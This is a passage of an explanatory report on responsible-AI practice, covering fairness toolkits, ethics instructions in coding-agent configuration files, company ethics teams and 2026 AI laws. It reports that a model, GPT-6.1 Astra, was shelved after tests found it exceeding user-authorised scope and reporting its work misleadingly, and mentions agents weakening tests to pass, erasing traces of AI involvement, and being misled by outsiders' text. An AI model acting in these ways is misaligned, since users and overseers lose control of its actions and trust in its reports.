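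Themis, described by Mim, tests for a different kind of unfairness. It generates test cases to find out whether a sensitive characteristic affects a program's decisions. For example, a tester can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. This detects direct discrimination without requiring a record of who was truly qualified, but it misses discrimination by a model that isn't given the applicant's sex and penalises applicants who attended a women's college.

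A team may also rely on a toolkit that nobody maintains any more. Mim identified 62 public software projects on fairness and found that only 20 were actively maintained.

### Misused measures and misread charts

In 2022, Wesley Deng and others asked practitioners to think aloud as they learned to use fairness toolkits, then ran an online survey to check whether the findings applied more widely. Practitioners needed help adapting the fairness measures to their own products and discussing the results with colleagues who did not write code. A toolkit can calculate the 0.4 in the loan example, but an engineer still has to explain to a product manager why it conflicts with a perfect score on another test.

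In a study published in 2023, Agathe Balayn and others gave 30 practitioners a model to develop and compared how they worked with and without fairness toolkits. They reported that the toolkits could draw attention to unfair results, but could also encourage people to treat fairness as a box to tick and overlook harms that no measure covered. In the loan example, a team could spend weeks on approval rates and never ask whether borrowers could afford the loans.

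Deng and colleagues found that organisations in finance, healthcare and recruitment often made fairness testing a formal requirement but seldom provided systematic support or people with the expertise to do it. If whoever runs the software chooses the fairness measure, that choice may also differ from what the public would want. In a 2022 survey that they cite, AI practitioners were more inclined than the public to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public gave more weight to safety and privacy.

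Even data scientists can misuse interpretability tools, which chart how much each fact, such as a person's age, influenced a model's predictions. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and others watched 11 data scientists use these tools to look for common problems in a dataset and a model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the charts too much, and few could accurately describe what they showed. A chart that looks scientific can therefore reassure a team about a faulty model, which is worse than having no chart if the team would otherwise have kept looking for problems.

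These studies support the view that lack of knowledge is a barrier, and their evidence is stronger than people's opinions of their own training. They also suggest that software is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because users need much of it to choose a measure and interpret the result.

### Language models that suggest harms

Newer tools try to help people who build products by writing prompts for a language model. Farsight, which Zijie Wang and others presented in 2024, works inside the program where a developer writes and tests prompts. It shows news stories about AI failures related to the draft prompt. It also uses a language model to suggest possible uses of the product, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit or add to these suggestions.

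The researchers tested Farsight with 42 people who build AI products. Participants identified possible harms of a product before using the tool and again, without help, afterwards. They did better the second time, which suggests that they had learned something, at least for the length of a session. They also found Farsight more useful than existing resources, and reported thinking more about the people who would use a product and about harms beyond the most immediate ones.

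Farsight also offers the link to real cases that McNamara and colleagues recommended. However, its suggestions come from a language model, which will tend to repeat harms that people have already written about. A developer who sees a long, fluent list may assume it is complete.

In 2025, Pooja Rao and others tested RiskRAG, a related system that drafts a report on a model's risks from existing model cards and records of real incidents. Developers preferred its reports to ordinary model cards. In a later test with developers, designers and media professionals, the reports encouraged people to choose between models more carefully. Choosing a model is closer to a real decision than listing harms. In both cases, the researchers measured how people thought about a product but did not follow the product to its release.

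### Ethics instructions for coding agents

Coding agents, which write and change programs, take directions from configuration files that developers store alongside the code. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public GitHub projects and looked for statements that matched any of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. Two language models classified the files, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

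They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects:

| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Contestability (people can challenge a decision) | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% |

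The statements are far more concrete than most ethics guidelines. In one file, the developers forbid the agent to weaken tests to make them pass, and in another they tell it to stop and ask the user for missing information instead of working around the gap. Developers appear to have turned principles into daily practice without much prompting, though not necessarily for ethical reasons. The researchers counted any instruction whose content matched a principle, whatever the developer's motive, and many of these instructions are simply good engineering. For example, keeping passwords out of public code also protects the project.

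The statements are also narrower than the principles. The 93 files on fairness that the researchers read dealt with translation, access for disabled people and plain language, and none mentioned discrimination or bias. Across all the principles, 57% of the samples they read named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20% named the software's users or society, so developers seem to write down the harms they would notice themselves.

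Of 95 files on accountability, most (57) required a person to approve the agent's actions beforehand, and only 15 called for a person to review its output. Approval can become a reflex when requests arrive every few minutes. The files also differed on whether to credit AI for its contributions. Of the 15 that addressed this, six included instructions for the agent to remove any trace of its involvement.

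Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these instructions. An agent may disregard a written instruction because of other text it reads, including text from outsiders who may want to mislead it. Developers can enforce some rules in other ways, such as with a permission setting that stops the agent from opening a file of passwords, but only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content were settings, scripts or similar files. That may be an undercount, because a script can block a harmful action without containing a sentence about it. Fairness rules would be harder to enforce, since no simple setting can detect that a loan model relies on a biased definition of "qualified".

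The study covers public projects, so companies' private files may differ. It would be fairly easy to test whether agents obey an ethical instruction. Researchers could give agents the same tasks with and without the instruction and repeat them thousands of times, which would avoid the small samples that affect nearly every test on people.

### Time, incentives and authority

Experiments on practitioners usually remove the conditions that interviewees complain about most. DocML's users had only 20 minutes for each task, but documentation was part of the task, and doing it thoroughly didn't put anyone's promotion at risk. Farsight's users had no launch date to meet. Boyd's engineers could question a dataset without having to tell a client that the project would be late. A tool that fails under these favourable conditions will probably fail in a company too, but success is much weaker evidence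 that it would work there.

Researchers could add some of these pressures to their experiments. They could tell half the participants that a product launches on Friday, or pay them for speed, and see whether a datasheet still makes a difference. In an ethical dilemma, a manager could reject the participant's first objection, and researchers could record whether participants given a code of ethics persist longer. Participants would not be risking a real job or visa, but such tests could show whether a tool still helps under mild pressure.

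The Volkswagen case shows why the conditions missing from the experiment matter. Developers in the experiment only had to say whether they would write the software. At Volkswagen itself, according to McNamara and colleagues, engineers recognised the problem and objected to management but did not go to the authorities, and the software went into the cars.

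## Company cases and legal rules that change authority, incentives and protection

The Volkswagen engineers had already recognised the problem, so another code or toolkit would have done little to help them. They needed somebody with the power to keep the software out of the cars, or a safe way to report it outside the company. Some remedies are meant to provide such power or protection by changing how a company works. It can let a named person delay a launch, count ethics work in performance reviews, move specialists closer to product decisions or protect people who raise concerns. Lawmakers can make some of these changes compulsory.

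### What practitioners asked for

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people, mostly Americans, who did ethics work at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked only on ethics, and 11 did ethics work on top of their official jobs. Most described organisations that acted only after bad press or under legal pressure. Some made use of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found out about a problem.

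Interviewees commonly complained about performance reviews. Managers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue, and volunteers struggled to fit ethics work into their evaluations. Interviewees wanted companies to include ethics work in the targets of whole product teams. A data scientist could then spend a week comparing results for men and women without falling behind colleagues. The effect of such targets depends on what the company counts. People will complete many impact assessments if the company rewards completion, and they will report trivial problems if it rewards the number found. Rewarding product managers for fixing problems that others find seems better, though it gives them a reason to prefer that nobody looks for problems.

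Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional company with these problems. Several groups wanted to give a veto over AI systems to people at many levels, including employees (through whistleblower protection), oversight committees, investors and board members, with nobody able to overrule a decision to stop.

A company would find it hard to operate if many people held absolute vetoes. Suppose ten people can each block a product, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless one. If they decide independently, a harmless product has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of being blocked.

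A milder remedy is to name an owner who can delay a launch. Before testing a hiring tool, for example, the team would agree on the largest gap in results between men and women it could accept. If the tool exceeded that gap, the owner would delay the launch until the team had fixed it. Anyone who wanted to launch anyway would have to persuade a more senior executive, who would record the reasons. The product manager could no longer assume that someone else had checked, and a named person would be responsible for any decision to ignore the result. Stanford HAI gives a similar example of a platform that names an owner for its recommendation system, sets thresholds for harm and documents who can approve a release. The arrangement will probably fail if the owner's bonus depends on the launch date.

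Companies also have to decide where to place specialists. A specialist inside a product team hears about plans early and knows the product well, but usually reports to the manager in charge of the launch, which a bad result would delay. A central group is more independent and can use the same methods on many products, but may hear of a launch too late to change much. One compromise is to place specialists in product teams but have the head of a central group decide their pay and promotion.

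The workshop groups noticed that these changes depend on one another. For instance, an open meeting about a company's values is of little use if employees are afraid to speak. These proposals are what committed people thought would help them, and Rakova and colleagues describe the workshop's participants as highly self-selected. A few interviewees already worked in organisations with reviews before release or a route for taking concerns to management, but the study did not measure whether their products were better.

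### Company values

A company might instead rely on the values it already states. For *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (2025), Maile, Brooks and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of five technology companies in the United Kingdom between June 2021 and March 2022. The companies included an internet provider, two large software companies and a small recruitment start-up. The researchers had set out to study character and leadership, and were surprised by how much interviewees knew and talked about their company's values.

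Interviewees said that values work when colleagues visibly live by them, when the values are true of the company, and when employees believe in them. At one company that valued teamwork, an interviewee said that when a newcomer acted egotistically, colleagues would remark in the corridor that the behaviour was not very collaborative. Employees said that another common value, challenging the status quo, made it easier to ask basic questions or disagree with a leader's plans.

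Maile and colleagues conclude that technology companies can encourage moral conduct by using their values effectively, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. The values that the companies shared were teamwork, challenge and putting customers first, and hardly any of the examples concern harm done by a product. For a company that sells hiring software, putting customers first means serving recruiters, who may care little about how the tool treats applicants. The values had also seldom been tested. One employee had never been told to follow an instruction after refusing it as wrong. Several employees thought that people who did not share the values would leave, so the remaining staff may agree partly because those who disagreed have left.

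The study's design also favoured positive answers. The companies had agreed to take part, contacts inside each one helped to find interviewees, and the researchers presented the project as a study of values and strengths of character. Even so, a start-up founder dismissed values as "corporatey things", and a graduate recruit said there was not much behind the right words. The most useful finding is probably that a value such as "challenge" gives employees an accepted way to phrase an objection. This could make other remedies work better, but it does not give employees the authority to stop a launch.

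### Ethics teams that companies cut

Several companies with published AI principles have since cut the teams that were meant to apply them. The best-known dispute took place at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had built and led the team for ethical AI. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Google told Gebru in 2020 to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. The head of Google's AI work said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Gebru called this an excuse for suppressing criticism. She says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 but kept the team.

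Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during wider redundancies. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive told the team at the time of the reorganisation that company leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The team had helped designers and engineers apply principles written by the central Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft kept.

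Meta did roughly the opposite in November 2023, when it broke up its central responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. This resembles the placement inside product teams that some practitioners wanted. Whether it helps depends on what the specialists do after the move, because a team that needs engineers for a launch can easily give them other work.

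In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the organisation that reviewed its products for risks, saying automated checks could replace some manual reviews. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team of six or seven people and moved them to other roles. That team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so its closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI tests products.

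These cases confirm what specialists told interviewers, that their jobs are insecure. They also show that a company can easily remove an ethics team that has no power over launches when priorities change. The work may continue after a team is closed, however. Microsoft's central office now oversees thousands of product reviews a year, though an outsider can't easily tell whether these reviews replaced the dismissed team's work. The central office could check that a product team had followed the rules, but someone still had to help that team work out what the rules meant for its product.

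### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October 2026. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help. Researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to Astra's doing worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

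This is how a launch review should work. Staff tested the product, the results fell below the company's standard, and the company did not launch it, though apparently no law required it to stop. The case shows that companies under commercial pressure do not always launch.

The case's implications for ethics work in general are less clear. OpenAI could compare its test results with those of an earlier model, whereas a team testing a hiring tool may have no agreed limit on the gap between men and women. Paying customers would also notice the fault. They don't want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a misleading account of its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix it. A hiring tool that turns away qualified women, however, may still satisfy the recruiters who pay for it.

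OpenAI also had other models to sell while it worked on a replacement, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The delay therefore cost OpenAI much less than a start-up would lose by cancelling its only product. The published accounts do not establish who made the final decision, or whether the safety staff could have stopped the launch if the company's leaders had wanted to go ahead.

The case suggests when a concern can prevail. The company had a standard before it saw the results, the failure was measurable, and a senior person was prepared to defend the decision in public. A bank could meet the same conditions for a credit model by setting a limit on wrongful refusals in advance, though it would first have to decide which refusals count as wrongful.

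### Who is responsible now

Donig, at All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes careers in responsible technology, tracked jobs in the field over four years. Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that ethics-focused jobs, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of the total in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance and regulation reached 66%. The remaining ethics jobs were increasingly temporary contracts with no power over what companies built.

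The falling share of ethics-focused jobs does not establish Donig's claim that the field has "largely evaporated". If there were 100 jobs in 2021 and 1,000 in 2025, ethics-focused jobs would have grown from 58 to 80 while their share fell from 58% to 8%. Donig does not give the number of jobs or explain how she classified them. Some of the compliance staff may test for bias under a different title.

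In the AI Index survey of business leaders, the share of companies that gave primary responsibility for AI governance to dedicated governance roles rose from 14% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, an increase of three percentage points. The survey did not count jobs, but Stanford HAI's list of highlights reports this as 17% growth in such roles, and Zweifel-Keegan repeats the claim in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association.

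| Function with primary responsibility for AI governance | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| Nobody | 9% | 5% |

In a survey of this size, the rise from 14% to 17% could easily be chance. The rise in risk and compliance and the fall in companies where nobody was responsible are large enough to be more convincing. They also fit Donig's figures better than the headline does, since the clearest growth in both sources is in compliance.

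That should help with unclear responsibility, though the type of owner matters. A compliance officer has a recognised reason to delay a launch that may break the law, but may raise no concern about a lawful product that harms people, which is where an ethicist would have been most useful. The survey also does not show whether any of these owners can delay a launch.

### Protected ways to raise a concern

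Employees who cannot stop a product themselves need someone to report their concerns to. Ryan and colleagues held three online workshops in the summer of 2021 with 19 people who worked on AI, many of them in cybersecurity and media. Two participants had left jobs over ethical concerns. One felt the company was building its business on customers not knowing what they were buying. The other had spent about six months trying to persuade an employer to stop relying on flawed research.

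Ryan and colleagues recommend that employees with ethical concerns be able to go to an ethics officer or committee instead of the manager responsible for the product. If that fails, an independent ombudsman could investigate, and a whistleblowing organisation could help to inform the public. Each step moves the decision further from the people who would lose by admitting the problem. The researchers also warn against letting one employee's moral views settle the matter, so a report should lead to an inquiry rather than determine its outcome.

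Employees have sometimes acted together instead of using formal routes. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to give up a contract to develop AI for the Pentagon, and Google withdrew from the work. About as many signed a protest after Gebru's departure, joined by some 4,000 academics, engineers and others, but Google did not change course. Numbers and publicity were evidently not enough by themselves in this second dispute, which was over managers' treatment of a critic rather than over a contract.

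Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 and leaked thousands of internal documents. She said the company knew that a safer algorithm would lead people to spend less time on the site and click on fewer advertisements. Mark Zuckerberg rejected this account. Few employees could do what Haugen did. Ryan and colleagues point out that whistleblowers risk smear campaigns and may struggle to find other work, so a law that only prevents dismissal protects them from only part of the danger. None of the workshops tested the proposed bodies, and an internal ethics officer whom the company can dismiss may offer little more protection than a sympathetic manager.

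### Ethics as good business

People without authority often try to persuade those who have it that ethics work is good for business. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners saw four ways to motivate leaders: making ethics work easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and invoking the law. Some people interviewed by Rakova and colleagues argued that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after it has hurt people and reached the press. Deng and colleagues also cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Some management scholars go further and want companies to make the financial value of ethics work part of their strategy.

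The argument has the great advantage of using reasons that managers already accept. Its weakness is that it covers only the ethics that pays. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly turns away qualified women, which costs them $1 million in lost earnings, and the repair would cost $200,000. The company expects a 10% chance that the problem will come out and cost it $1.5 million in customers and legal fees. Self-interest favours the repair only if

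p × L + B > C

where p is the chance of discovery, L is the company's loss, B is any extra revenue from the better product and C is the cost of the repair. If B is zero, the left side comes to $150,000, so the company saves money by leaving the tool alone. Yet the repair would spare the women five times what it costs. Their loss does not appear in the formula, except through the chance that it will one day hurt the company.

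Deng and colleagues cite several studies that support this objection. Some organisations adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others followed ethical practices only where these suited their business. Practitioners said that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. A specialist who has always justified fairness by its returns also has no argument left if those returns disappear.

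It would be wrong to conclude that practitioners should avoid the argument, since many have no better one.

### How regulation changes the decision

A law can change the calculation by imposing fines, which increase the company's loss, or by requiring audits, which make discovery more likely. If a yearly audit raised the chance of discovery in the hiring example from 10% to 30%, the expected loss would rise to $450,000, more than the cost of the repair. A law can also make the calculation irrelevant by banning a product or requiring a test before sale.

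Specialists had already described legal risk as their most effective argument, and Deng and colleagues report that it works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Companies may write policies and hire staff even before a rule takes effect, though a rule presumably has less of this effect if lawmakers keep postponing it.

The law also limits which concerns employees feel entitled to raise. Many participants in Ryan and colleagues' study said their organisations cared only about what was legal. Google's work for the Pentagon broke no law, so a compliance department would have had no reason to object.

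### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act covers the widest range of ordinary products. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, including tools that rank job applicants or assess people's credit, were due to begin in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws.

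Makers of high-risk systems will then have to manage risks throughout a system's life, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. They will also have to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff, which comes close to requiring a named owner. But for most of the listed uses, the maker will assess its own compliance.

The American state laws are narrower. They cover "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and their main duties apply to the few developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

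| Law | Main duties | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

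New York has opened registration for developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these companies.

Of the legal measures, California's whistleblower protection most directly addresses the fear that engineers describe in interviews. It forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and keep directors informed.

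But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must be reporting either a breach of the act itself or a danger from a "catastrophic risk", such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act does not protect an engineer who reports that a bank's model lends less to women, though California's general labour law does protect employees who report a suspected breach of other laws, including those against discrimination. Employees who report harm that is lawful and falls short of catastrophe remain largely unprotected.

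Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The postponement weakens this protection for now, because someone who discovers that a hiring tool's makers never checked their data for bias may have no breach of the Act to report until December 2027.

### Symbolic compliance

A company can obey a rule without changing its products. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and trace the idea to Lauren Edelman's research on American employment law. Anti-discrimination laws left much unclear about what employers had to do, so companies set up offices, policies and complaint procedures. Courts came to treat these as evidence that an employer had acted properly, even where its treatment of workers had not changed, so companies in effect helped to define what the law required of them. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in corporate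 privacy work. Symbolic compliance is a legal form of decoupling, with the added danger that courts may accept it as proper compliance.

Other research suggests that vague laws can help. Rakova and colleagues cite Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that uncertainty about privacy rules made companies rely on their own privacy experts' judgement, which gave those experts more power and encouraged companies to go beyond a fixed list of requirements. Both accounts can be true if the outcome depends on who interprets the rule. An expert with access to the board can use a vague duty to demand more from the company, while an expert without that access may only supply the documents.

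Since 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit and notify applicants. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Many of the rest may have used their discretion to avoid the requirements, but the researchers could not tell how many were breaking the law.

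The frontier laws carry a related risk because developers write their own safety frameworks. A company that promises little can keep its promises more easily than a cautious one that promises a lot. Independent audits should catch a company that ignores its framework, but they will do less about a weak framework if auditors only check whether the company followed it.

Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about each risk they identified. For a hiring tool, this would mean recording the gap in its results between men and women, the fixes the team considered, who chose among them and the result of a second test. A company could still make up good reasons for its choice afterwards, but it would find it harder to fake a second test showing a smaller gap. They also want rules to support training, staff and ways to escalate concerns,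 because a company without people able to do this work can produce little more than documents.

### What a case can prove

OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that an AI company can hold back a product for safety, and the dismissals at Microsoft show that an established ethics team is not necessarily secure. Neither case shows how common such events are. Journalists report the cancellation of a famous model or the departure of a well-known researcher, but they rarely hear about a two-week delay to fix a hiring tool. The public record therefore leaves out most small successes and small failures.

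Causes are also hard to separate in individual cases. Microsoft cut its team while it was rushing to release language models, so the rush could have caused any decline in its products. The new state laws will not provide a clean comparison either, because the same few developers do business in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's rules for hiring tools offer a better one. Researchers could measure how these tools treat qualified men and women before and after December 2027, and compare them with similar tools sold only outside the EU.

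A case with documents can show who knew what, and when, better than many interviews can. Haugen's files let outsiders compare what Facebook's staff had written with what its leaders said in public. Most disputes between an engineer and a manager leave no such record, or none that anyone outside the company sees.
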